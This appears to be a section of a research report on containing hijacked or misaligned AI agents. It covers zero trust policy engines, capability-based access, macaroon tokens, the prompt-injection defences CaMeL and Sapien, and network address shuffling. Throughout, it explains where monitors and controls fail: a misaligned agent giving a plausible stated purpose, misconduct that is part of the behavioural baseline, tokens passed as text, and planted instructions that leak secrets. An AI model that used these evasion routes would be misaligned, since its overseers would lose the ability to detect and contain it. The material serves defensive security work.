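The policy database is sensitive even if the agent can only read it. It lists services and the accounts that may use them, and NIST warns that this can show an attacker which accounts are most worth taking over. An agent that reads it could learn about C and D without scanning anything. Many organisations also keep network settings in a code repository and apply changes automatically. If C holds those settings, an agent with permission to edit code in C may also be able to change the graph.

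In 2020, organisations were starting to use AI and other software agents to manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. NIST warned that year that an attacker might trick such an agent into granting access. An AI agent that can change access rules should therefore count as part of the enforcement system, and the agents it supervises should not be able to send it instructions.

Enforcement points can also fail by going offline. Services cannot connect to each other without the policy administrator's permission, so if it goes down, an organisation's work can stop. NIST suggests running copies in several places. If an organisation instead lets traffic through whenever the check is unavailable, an attacker has a reason to take the check offline.

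### Valid identity and unknown intent

NIST argues that zero trust keeps a compromised account from moving laterally, because the policy engine will continue to refuse requests for services the account is not authorised to use. This holds for direct requests but not for transitive paths, where A reaches C through B and the engine permits both the request from A to B and the request from B to C.

The identity check establishes which account is calling, and the permission check establishes what that account may do, but neither establishes the purpose of the call. If an agent is authorised to edit code, its edits pass both checks whether it is correcting a mistake or deliberately introducing a weakness.

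Checking behaviour can narrow this gap. NIST distinguishes engines that evaluate each request alone from those that also use the caller's history. In its example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. An engine that uses history may raise an alarm if the number suddenly passes 100, even though each request is permitted. The same method could catch a code-review agent that begins opening hundreds of unrelated projects, and the administrator could close its session or ask a human to approve the next step.

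Detecting unusual behavior depends on knowing what is normal. An employee's habits change slowly, while an agent may review code in the morning and migrate a database in the afternoon. If the agent has been misaligned since its first day, its misconduct may be part of the baseline. When traffic is encrypted, a network monitor may see only which machines communicate, when and how much, so it would not detect a small harmful edit sent at the usual time to the usual repository.

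Rare misconduct also makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose that an organisation's agents make a million requests a day, of which ten are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine will be real. The defender can reduce false alarms by giving each agent one narrow job, which makes unusual requests easier to recognise.

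Speed also matters because an agent can do a lot before anyone reads an alert. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. A defender can automate part of the response by revoking an agent's identity as soon as it makes a clearly forbidden request.

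Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The engine could then compare the stated purpose with the request, and flag an agent that claims to be fixing a website but asks for salary records. But the same model writes the stated purpose and chooses the action, so a misaligned agent can supply a purpose that fits the request.

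## Capabilities: granting only what a task needs

A policy engine usually grants permissions by account, so an agent with varied work always has the permissions for every task it might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to an identity that the agent keeps across tasks.

Capabilities, which long predate AI agents, are a way to grant a program only the access its task needs. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits specific actions on it. A program without a capability for the code repository cannot request to open it, no matter who runs the program.

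### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems use access lists instead. Each file has a list of accounts and what each may do, and the system checks that list for the caller's account whenever a program asks for the file. The program therefore has ambient authority, which is permission based on who runs it, whether or not the task needs it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives the example of Solitaire, a card game that needs to draw in a window and save a score but on an ordinary computer can delete any file the player can.

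Dennis and Van Horn (1966) described the alternative in a paper on computers that run programs for several users at once. They gave each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and set what the computation could do with it, for instance read but not write. A computation used a capability by giving its position in the list, so it could not even refer to an object not on the list.

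The two designs can record the same facts. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a C-list is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this resemblance has misled people, because the comparison leaves out how the table changes and how programs refer to resources. Access lists must name callers, so administrators prefer callers that seldom change, such as user accounts. Miller et al. knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate caller, whereas capability systems do so routinely. Two agents running under one account would have identical permissions under an access list but could have different C-lists.

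Miller shows the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command starts a program called `cp` and gives it two file names. `cp` must open the files itself, so it needs permission for any file the user might name. In the second command, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them, already open, to a program called `cat`, which needs access to nothing else. Unix gives both programs all of the user's authority, but only `cat` could do its job without it. An agent that receives a written task and an employee's login is in the same position as `cp`.

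### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is especially risky in a program that acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Customers who ran a compiler, which translates source code into a working program, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records.

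One customer gave the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer lacked permission to write to that file, but the compiler had it, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The debugging output therefore overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. Engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 logical operators. With capabilities, the compiler would have had a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have had to supply one for the debugging file. A customer with no access to the billing records could not have supplied a capability for them.

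A hijacked agent resembles the compiler, since it has the user's authority and takes direction from somebody else's text. A capability system would have stopped Tymshare's customer, who supplied a file name but had no capability for the file. Someone who plants instructions in an email, however, needs no capabilities, because the agent uses those it already holds. Capabilities limit what the attacker can make the agent do, but they do not stop the agent from misusing those it needs for its task.

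### Four ways to come to hold a capability

Because programs cannot forge capabilities, a defender can list every way in which a program might get one. Miller gives four:

- **Initial conditions.** The program already holds the capability when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood.** The program creates a resource, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- **Endowment.** A program that holds the capability creates a new program and gives it the capability from the start.
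- **Introduction.** A program that holds references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other.

All of these except the first depend on an existing reference or on creating something new. Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of programs, nothing either group does can connect them.

Granting an agent only the capabilities its task needs bounds its reachable set, R. Miller distinguishes permission, which covers what a program can do directly, from authority, which also covers effects it can cause through other programs. R corresponds to authority. As with the firewall rules, a defender can find the worst case by treating every program as hostile and following references outward from the agent, and R contains nothing beyond what this search reaches.

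If the six-node network has one reference for each permitted connection, the calculation still gives a worst case of P, B, I, C and D. Capabilities help because the nodes can be much smaller than machines. Suppose the build server, B, runs each build as a separate job. The agent on A receives a reference to one job, which builds the website. That job receives, by endowment, a reference that only allows it to read the website's code in the repository, C. Neither reference leads to the database, D.

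| Capabilities in the network | R in the worst case |
|---|---|
| references to whole machines | P, B, I, C, D |
| A holds P and one build job, which can read one project | P, I, one build job, one project (read-only) |
| the same, with an isolated read-only package copy instead of P | package copy, one build job, one project (read-only) |

Unlike removing the firewall's link from A to B, this leaves the agent able to build the website.

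Unlike the firewall calculation, the table assumes that the agent might take over the build job, but not the software on B that separates jobs or the software on C that enforces read-only access. Miller calls such a layer a platform and describes it as a central point of failure for every program that runs on it. The defender still has to guess what the agent could take over, but now has to consider only a few platforms instead of every program.

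The bound also requires that programs cannot pass capabilities as ordinary data. Operating systems such as KeyKOS and EROS keep capabilities separate from data, so a program that can exchange text with another cannot necessarily hand over its capabilities. According to Miller and colleagues, the long-standing belief that capability systems cannot confine a program comes from a 1984 argument that overlooked this requirement by assuming a program could write a capability anywhere it could write text.

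### Operating systems that enforce the graph

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the innermost software that controls a computer's memory and devices, and it manages access through capabilities. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved with a computer-checked proof that programs running on it cannot gain authority beyond what a stated policy allows, or change data that the policy puts off limits. The result extends to the kernel's actual C code because earlier work had proved that the code matches its specification.

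The proof assumes that the hardware and the start-up code work correctly. The policy must also meet certain conditions. In particular, it may not let programs on opposite sides of a boundary freely pass each other capabilities. seL4 therefore provides strong evidence for one platform on one machine. That evidence does not cover the repository software on C, which would need its own checks. Most agents also expect an ordinary Linux command line, which they could get only inside a virtual machine on top of seL4.

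Capsicum, which Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented in 2010, adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a widely used Unix-like operating system. A program opens the files and connections it needs and then enters "capability mode", which it cannot leave. It can then use what it already has open, within the limits set for each item, but cannot open anything else by name. The developers confined the Chromium web browser this way with about 100 lines of code. Capability mode suits programs like `cat`, but programs like `cp` need rewriting or a helper that opens files for them.

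### One repository, read-only, for ten minutes

Machines on a network have no common kernel to guard their references, so a capability that travels between them has to be text that the receiving service can recognise as genuine. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token, designed so that any holder can restrict what it permits without asking the service that issued it.

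Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short signature. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the key, or work out the key from the signature. Suppose the repository, C, has a secret key, K. At 14:00 it issues a token to a launcher, a program that the defender runs outside the agent's control. The launcher adds three restrictions, which the designers call caveats:

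```
S0 = HMAC(K,  "token 4817")
S1 = HMAC(S0, "repository = website")
S2 = HMAC(S1, "operation = read")
S3 = HMAC(S2, "time < 14:10")
```

Each signature is the key for the next. The agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions and only the last signature, S3. When the agent presents the token, C looks up K, recalculates the chain and compares the result with S3. C then checks that the request satisfies every restriction, using its own clock for the time.

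The agent cannot remove the time limit, because the shorter token would need S2 as its signature and nobody can calculate S2 from S3. Changing "read" to "write" produces a chain that no longer matches. Adding a line that permits writing also fails, because C requires all the restrictions to hold and no request is both a read and a write. These protections depend on the launcher keeping S0 away from the agent, because S0 is the signature of a token with no restrictions.

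Delegation works the same way. To limit a helper agent to reading the documentation, the agent can add a fourth restriction, calculate S4 with S3 as the key, and pass on the result. The helper's token can never permit more than the agent's own. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies narrowing a capability as the hard part of delegation, because early capability systems made it easy to pass one on but difficult to narrow it first.

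Expiry is a simple form of revocation, and Birgisson and colleagues note that macaroons are efficient enough to be issued with lifetimes of only seconds. For longer tasks, a restriction can require fresh proof from another service, such as one that checks whether the defender has withdrawn the token. If that service stops supplying proofs, the agent's token and every token derived from it stop working when the last proof expires. Programs on a single machine can achieve the same result with a forwarder, which Redell described in 1974. The agent receives a reference to a small program that passes requests on to the real resource, and the defender can tell that program to stop.

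Revoking an agent's access is harder when it came from several sources. VERA, a system covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), lets a defender cut one link in a chain of delegation. The agent keeps its access if another independent chain is still valid. This avoids interrupting legitimate work, but a defender who wants to stop an agent completely has to find every chain.

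Another drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires K and anyone with K can create unrestricted tokens. If an organisation puts K on a gateway in front of C, the gateway becomes as sensitive as C's own access rules.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

A token can limit which repository an agent reads, but it doesn't prevent instructions in that repository from influencing what the agent does next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this with CaMeL, a system that splits the agent's work between two language models. The first, the planner, turns the user's request into a short program but never sees the emails, web pages or files that the program will process. The second reads those but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks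 a security policy before each tool call.

CaMeL attaches labels, which it calls capabilities, to data. The labels record, for example, who may read a value, so the word "capability" has a looser meaning here than in Dennis and Van Horn's work. If the user asks for a summary of meeting notes, a policy can stop the program from sending the summary to anyone who was not entitled to see the notes.

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic user tasks in settings such as an office workspace and a bank. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

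*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger drop in performance when it tested CaMeL with teams of agents, in which one agent assigns work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write its whole program before it sees any data, so it needs a description of what each tool will return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool's description to get reasonable results.

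They also adapted AgentDojo for teams, and CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in only 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5. Those low figures offer weaker assurance than a guarantee that holds by design, because the benchmark's fixed attacks may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

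That single-agent guarantee did not extend to a team of agents. Text that one agent correctly treated as untrusted data could become part of the written instructions it gave to the next agent, whose planner then trusted it. This is another transitive path, through agents instead of machines. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate to zero but lowered task success on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points.

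CaMeL is designed to defend against hijacking. If the planner is misaligned, it can write a harmful program in response to an innocent request, and only the security policies can block that program.

### Sapien: a policy for each request

Sapien, a system developed mainly at Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), assumes the worst about the agent, including that an attacker has altered the model itself. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. The policy-writing model sees no outside data that could contain planted instructions. Ordinary software then compares every tool call with the policy.

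Sapien's policies depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, and a hijacked agent could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transaction history first, and then permit a payment only to a sender in that history and for the matching amount. If a task depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

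Tiffany and colleagues checked whether each Sapien policy would permit an attack if the agent did everything the attacker wanted. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Lists of allowed tools stopped about half as many on Toolathlon. Task success stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. Progent, an earlier system with rules for individual tool calls, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. This result isn't directly comparable with Sapien's, because it measures how often particular attacks succeeded against a real model, while Sapien's figures assume an agent that offers no resistance.

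Sapien's test is more relevant to containing a misaligned agent, and in it Sapien leaves between 15% and 38% of the attacks on long tasks possible. The figures also depend on a sound policy-writing model, tools that behave as documented, and every action passing through Sapien. If the user's request is vague, the policy will be broad.

### Command lines, browsers and stray credentials

Many agents have a tool whose normal use bypasses this kind of control and gives them ambient authority again. A command line counts as one tool, but it can start any program on the machine, and each program runs with the full authority of the account. A careful policy for sending email achieves little if the agent can also run a mail program. A browser logged in to many websites has the same problem, because it automatically attaches the user's credentials to each request.

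The defender can restrict the account or container in which the command line runs, and this may interfere with the agent's work less than one would expect. *Permission Denied* (2026) applied a strict policy based on NIST guidance to Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the agents' success rate ranged from 65.1% to 72.5% across three policy conditions. Such a policy narrows ambient authority but is not tailored to each task.

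Tokens can also spread more easily than kernel-protected capabilities, because a macaroon works for anyone who holds it and an agent that can send text can send a token. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that traditional capability systems trust each program to protect its own credentials. That trust is misplaced if the agent is misaligned. A short lifetime limits the damage, although ten minutes is long enough to download most repositories. The launcher can also restrict the token to A's network address. A more thorough method is to keep the token outside the agent, in a proxy that adds it to approved requests. Because the proxy then acts for several parties, it must identify which task each request belongs to, or it will become a confused deputy.

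Credentials left in files are stray capabilities. A database password in an old script on A gives the agent a reference that no one has recorded on a graph, although a firewall may still block the connection. In Miller's terms, the password is part of the initial conditions, so a defender who calculates the reachable set without first searching A for such files starts from the wrong graph. A credential stored with a service's address adds to both of the agent's sets, because it reveals that the service exists and permits its use. A credential shared by many systems is worse, and one contributed to OpenAI's failure of July 2026.

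### Harm within permitted actions

Even a well-chosen capability permits some harmful acts. Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent the job of uploading a status report to an approved service, and planted instructions telling it to include a secret. With a strict sandbox, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another, because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads. When they added a component that forwarded approved requests, both the legitimate reports and the secrets got through, because the rule checked only where the data was going, not what it contained. A filter for known secrets stopped some of the leaks without blocking legitimate work, but two attacks in the larger set still got past it. The experiments used only one small model, but even one such leak shows that approving a destination is not enough.

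*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale by replaying AgentDojo's recorded actions through a policy gateway. The gateway left 91 of the 97 user tasks workable and blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals. It blocked 99% in the office and banking settings but only 66% in the travel setting, where attackers wanted the agent to take actions such as creating a calendar entry or writing a hotel review. Those actions are ordinary for a travel assistant, and the harm comes from the content the agent writes.

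### Tasks whose needs nobody can list in advance

Miller observed in 2006 that the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, so a fixed list written at the start will grant either too little or too much. The problem is harder for an agent with an open-ended task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack that a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. Agents don't necessarily limit themselves to the authority they need. In tests the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of scenarios.

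Miller's solution is to grant authority at the moment the program needs it. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose IntentCap, which does this for agents by issuing short-lived leases. A language model drafts each lease from the user's request and other context, and a fixed program checks it before any action takes effect. This keeps the agent's authority small at any given time, but something other than the agent still has to judge whether each new request is justified. If people make that judgement, they may face hundreds of requests a day and start approving them without much thought. If software makes it, a misaligned agent can still get write access whenever a failing build justifies the request.

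## Changing addresses and ports

An old script on machine A may contain the database's address and password, but the address helps an agent only while it is still correct. Address shuffling, a form of moving target defense, changes machines' network addresses at intervals so that addresses from old records and scans stop working.

Legitimate programs also need to know where to connect. To keep them working, *OpenFlow random host mutation* (Jafarian, Al-Shaer and Duan, 2012) proposes that each machine keep its real address while other machines reach it through a virtual address that changes.

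### One connection under random host mutation

The 2012 design runs on a software-defined network, in which a central program called the controller tells the switches (the devices that pass data between machines) how to handle traffic. Suppose A needs to reach the build server, B. B's real address is 10.0.0.5, and its virtual address for the next minute is 10.0.0.87.

1. A asks the name service for B's address.
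2. The name service looks up the real address, but the controller replaces it in the reply with the current virtual address, 10.0.0.87.
3. A opens a connection to 10.0.0.87. The switch nearest A replaces A's real address with A's own virtual address.
4. The traffic crosses the network under the two virtual addresses.
5. The switch nearest B changes 10.0.0.87 back to 10.0.0.5 and delivers the traffic. Replies go through the same translations in reverse.

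Neither machine needs new software, and neither receives the other's real address. When the minute ends, the controller picks another virtual address for B at random, such as 10.0.0.201, and 10.0.0.87 stops accepting new connections. The reply in step 2 has an expiry time, which tells A when to request the address again. An open connection keeps its old address until it closes, so B may have several virtual addresses at once.

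In *Random Host Mutation for Moving Target Defense*, Al-Shaer, Duan and Jafarian adapted the idea to ordinary networks, where a gateway in front of each group of machines translates the addresses. Routers take time to learn where a new range of addresses lies, so this version assigns a machine a new range only occasionally but changes its address within that range frequently. The gateways calculate each new address from a shared secret key and the number of the current interval, so they agree on it without exchanging messages every time.

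Al-Shaer and colleagues ran the system on part of their university's network, with up to nine moving machines. File downloads, video streaming and web browsing continued through many address changes. On a larger network, they ran 100 scans over 90 minutes and compared the results with the machines' actual addresses. The scans found no more than 3% of them. This is good evidence that the system protects against attackers who compile a list of targets and use it later, but weaker evidence that it protects against an attacker that connects as soon as it finds a machine.

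### Port hopping

Services can also move from port to port on the same machine, which is called port hopping. A remote-login service might accept connections on port 41,207 now and on port 9,318 a minute later. In *Effectiveness of Port Hopping as a Moving Target Defense*, Luo, Wang and Cai (2014) modelled an attacker's chance of finding a vulnerable service, which depends on the number of available ports, the number of probes (connection attempts to see what responds), the number of vulnerable services and how often services hop. They concluded that port hopping is effective, but a machine has only 65,536 port numbers to hop between.

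Callers also need to learn the current port. In most shuffling schemes, they look up a name and get back an address without a port. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2017) explain in *Random domain name and address mutation (RDAM) for thwarting reconnaissance attacks* that the defender can either change the software on every client or use a device outside the client to translate the usual port number into the current one. They point out that such a device also translates for an attacker on the same physical network as the client. An agent on A could therefore keep using B's usual port number without noticing that the real one had changed.

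*FRVM* (Sharma, Kim and colleagues, 2018) combines the two ideas by giving each service on a machine its own changing virtual address. An attacker who finds one machine's website doesn't automatically know where to find that machine's database.

### How much shuffling slows a search

*Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014) uses probability to work out when shuffling is worthwhile. It models a network with n addresses, v of which belong to vulnerable machines, and an attacker who probes k addresses.

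In a static network, the attacker never needs to try the same address twice. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attacker can choose k addresses in C(n, k) ways, and C(n − v, k) of these choices miss every vulnerable machine. If all choices are equally likely, the chance of finding at least one is

```
P(static) = 1 − C(n − v, k) / C(n, k)
```

Now suppose that every machine moves to a random address after each probe. An address that was empty a moment ago may be in use now, so the attacker can't rule anything out. Each probe misses with probability 1 − v/n, whatever happened before, and the chance of at least one success is

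```
P(shuffled) = 1 − (1 − v/n)^k
```

For a network with 256 addresses and one vulnerable machine, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Probes | Static network | Shuffled after every probe |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

After 256 probes, the attacker is certain to have found the machine in the static network and has a 63% chance of having found it in the shuffled one. In the static network, the machine is equally likely to turn up on any probe from the 1st to the 256th, so the search takes 128.5 probes on average. In the shuffled network, each probe has a 1 in 256 chance of finding it, so the average is 256. Shuffling roughly doubles the average number of probes. Shuffling even faster would not help, because the attacker already learns nothing from a miss.

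Shuffling addresses less often gives less protection. If the addresses change after every m probes, where m divides n evenly, the average search for one machine takes n − (m − 1)/2 probes. With 256 addresses and a change after every 128 probes, the average is 192.5. An attacker that sends 1,000 probes a second could try all 256 addresses more than 200 times in a minute, so a network that changes its addresses once a minute is effectively static during a scan.

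The advantage also shrinks as the number of vulnerable machines grows. With ten vulnerable machines among 256 addresses, the attacker finds the first after an average of 23.4 probes in the static network and 25.6 in the shuffled one. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that shuffling is an acceptable defence when a large address space contains few vulnerable systems.

The size of the space matters far more than the shuffling. The next table shows the average time to find one target at 1,000 probes a second.

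| Space to search | Static | Shuffled after every probe |
|---|---|---|
| 256 addresses | 0.13 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 65,536 ports on one machine | 33 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 256 addresses with 65,536 ports each | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 64-bit address space | 292 million years | 585 million years |

Sharma and colleagues report results that look more impressive than these. They say their scheme stops about 99% of reconnaissance, but this assumes the attacker tries only 1% of the addresses. The chance of finding a given machine is then just under 1% with shuffling and exactly 1% without it. They also report a fivefold improvement for a network with five machines. This seems to come from mismatched formulas, since the static network's formula counts finding any of the five machines, while the shuffled network's counts finding one particular machine.

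Al-Shaer and colleagues' calculations for worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, agree better with the model. In a network with 10,000 vulnerable machines among about 17 million addresses, shuffling the addresses roughly doubled the time a worm took to spread. It had no effect on worms that pick addresses at random and may repeat them, because those worms don't keep track of which addresses they have tried.

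### Moving through a 64-bit space

IPv6 gives even a small local network 2^64 addresses. *Chhoyhopper* (Rizvi and Heidemann, 2021) uses this space to hide a remote-login server that changes its address every minute. The client and server each hash a shared secret, the time in minutes and a fixed extra value to get the last 64 bits of the address. The server accepts connections at two addresses at once, in case their clocks differ slightly.

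Rizvi and Heidemann calculate that even an attacker sending 200 million probes a second would need about 3,000 years to find the server, and would then have at most two minutes to use the address. If a million servers shared the address space, two would end up with the same address only about once in 70 years.

By the formulas above, finding a server that stayed at one random address would still take about 1,500 years at that speed. Changing the address instead protects against somebody seeing it in passing traffic or finding it in a log. As with single-packet authorization, the protection depends on a key, and an agent on a machine that has the key can calculate the address.

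### Predicting scans and predicting addresses

A small office network that doesn't use IPv6 may have only 256 addresses. *LLM* (Li, 2026) tries to compensate for this small number by moving machines to evade scanners. The title stands for "LSTM Look-Ahead Moving Target Defense" and doesn't refer to large language models. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a type of neural network that learns patterns in sequences.

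In Li's scheme, the controller records attempts to contact unused addresses and treats them as suspicious. Three LSTMs, each trained on a different style of scanning, predict by vote which addresses the attacker will try next. If a machine is at one of those addresses, the controller changes its address. When nobody is scanning, machines still change addresses every 10 seconds by default.

Li tested the scheme on an emulated network with 8 machines and 256 addresses. A scanner that switched between styles hit fewer machines under Li's scheme than under random host mutation or Sharma and colleagues' scheme. The small address pool favoured Li's scheme, because random host mutation needs many more addresses to work well. Against purely random scanning, which has no pattern to learn, Li's scheme did about as well as random host mutation.

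The test has several gaps. Li found no suitable public data on real scans, so the models learned from simulated ones, and the attackers in the test used the same styles of scanning. Li did not test attackers who know about the predictor and try to mislead it. Li also measured network performance only up to four probes a second, far below the speed of a fast scan. The largest gap for containment is that the simulated attacker finds machines only by scanning, while approved clients in the same network can look up a name and get the current address.

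Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* that moving target defense loses its advantage if the changes follow a fixed pattern, because an attacker with enough time will learn to predict them. Sandia National Laboratories and Purdue University tested this on a type of network that links the instruments in many military aircraft and has only 31 addresses. They trained an LSTM on records of address changes and scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The LSTM scored 0.9 against one shuffling routine but only 0.2 against a more dynamic one, as Sandia Lab News reports in *Hackers could try to take over a military aircraft*. *Machine Learning Based Resilience Testing of an Address Randomization Cyber Defense*, the project's journal article by Vugrin, Jenkins and colleagues, adds that simpler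 models could detect whether a network was shuffling its addresses.

Al-Shaer and colleagues and Rizvi and Heidemann both calculate addresses from a secret, because nobody can feasibly find the pattern in a good cryptographic generator's output without its key. A Sandia researcher told Sandia Lab News that randomness produced by software always has a hidden pattern that someone can discover, but in practice this applies to weak generators.

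Some shuffling schemes rely on a cloud provider to assign new addresses. Almohri, Watson and Evans (2019), in *Predictability of IP Address Allocations for Cloud Computing Platforms*, studied the addresses that Amazon's and Google's cloud services assign to customers. Simple models could narrow down which address a new machine would get, so a defence that relies on those services has a smaller effective address space than it seems to.

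### An agent that can ask for the address

An agent with legitimate work on B can ask the name service for B's current virtual address, and ask again after each change, so it doesn't have to search for B or predict its address. Al-Shaer and colleagues expected scanners to avoid the name service, partly because lookups increase the risk of detection and partly because scanners may not know the names. Neither reason applies to an agent that looks up B all day as part of its job and has the name in its task description.

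Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling gives no protection against an attacker who knows a machine's fixed name, so they change the names as well. Users log in to a separate server to get the current names of the machines they are allowed to use, and a machine inside the network accepts connections only from internal callers that have looked up its current name. Guessing a name is difficult because there are about 2.4 billion possible six-character names. An agent with a valid login still receives the names of the machines its account can use, so protection against such an agent depends on that account's permissions.

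In MacFarland and Shue's *The SDN Shuffle*, each client gets a different address for the same server at every lookup, and the address works only for that client, so an agent on A couldn't use an address that the server had given to another machine. But a misaligned agent on A is a malicious program running under an ordinary account on an approved client, and MacFarland and Shue note that such a program could learn the client's address for the server and open its own connection.

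How much an address change costs the agent depends on what it already has:

| What the agent has | After B's address changes |
|---|---|
| an old virtual address for B | it can't open a new connection with it |
| B's name and permission to look it up | it gets the new address on request |
| an open connection to B | the connection continues under random host mutation |
| the shared secret, in a scheme like Chhoyhopper | it can calculate the new address |

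In the six-node network, shuffling leaves the reachable set unchanged, because an agent that takes over B can look up the code repository just as B does. Shuffling shrinks the discoverable set if the name service withholds the addresses of the repository and the database from A. The database address in the old script then stops working, and if the agent scans for the new one, its attempts to contact unused addresses may expose it.

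### Broken connections and other costs

Shuffling increases the load on the name service. Programs normally store an address for a while after looking it up, but under shuffling they have to look it up again after each change. MacFarland and Shue set lookup results to expire after five seconds or less. Al-Shaer and colleagues warn that expiry times of a few seconds could create heavy traffic, while longer ones limit how often addresses can change.

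Translating addresses also strains network equipment. MacFarland and Shue cite tests in which some switches could set up only 150 new connections a second and others only 750. To avoid this limit, they move the translation to the servers. In Al-Shaer and colleagues' version, the controller has to assign address ranges without overloading the routers' tables. This calculation took at most about 1.5 seconds for 100 moving machines but up to 109 seconds for 300. Under tighter limits, it sometimes failed.

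Firewall rules written for specific addresses also stop matching when the addresses change. Al-Shaer and colleagues suggest that firewalls outside the gateways accept all traffic to the unused address space and that the gateways drop any traffic that doesn't match a current virtual address. The gateways then take over this filtering from the firewalls, so a gateway fault matters more.

Broken connections are the most obvious problem for users. An older scheme called NASR changed machines' real addresses, which interrupted whatever they were doing, and it could change each address at most once every 15 minutes. Random host mutation avoids these interruptions by letting open connections keep their old addresses, but this also preserves any connection the agent opened before a change. If the defender instead cuts every connection at each change, the agent is disconnected along with everyone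 else, but it can look up the new address and reconnect.

Some systems can't tolerate such interruptions. Electric vehicle charging stations keep connections to their management system open for hours, and Plaka, Asplund and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Networks*, argue that cutting these on a schedule would look just like the attack they want to prevent. Their system changes addresses only when it detects an attack. In an emulated network with ten wireless chargers, the whole response took 17.9 milliseconds and no charger went offline. In a test without an attacker, an address change raised the delay of a single packet to 0.236 milliseconds, from an average of 0.075. But addresses stay the same until the system detects an attack, so an agent that has raised no alarm faces a static network.

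## Changing routes, machines and software on a schedule

Besides changing addresses, a defender can regularly reroute traffic, restart machines from a clean copy, replace one web server program with another, and have programs rearrange their own memory. Each change removes something different that an attacker could rely on.

| What changes | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
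| network route | knowledge of which links the traffic crosses | addresses, passwords and control of machines |
| physical host of a virtual machine | a position next to the target on the same hardware | everything learned over the network |
| whole machine, rebuilt from a clean image | control of the machine and anything left on it | copied data and passwords, knowledge of the original flaw |
| server software | an attack prepared for one program | addresses and passwords |
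| memory layout | the location of code and data in a running program | attacks that don't depend on those locations |

Virtual machines are simulated computers, several of which can share one physical machine. Moving a virtual machine to another physical machine makes sense if a hostile one on the same hardware can pick up traces of its data. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) models this threat.

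### Memory layout

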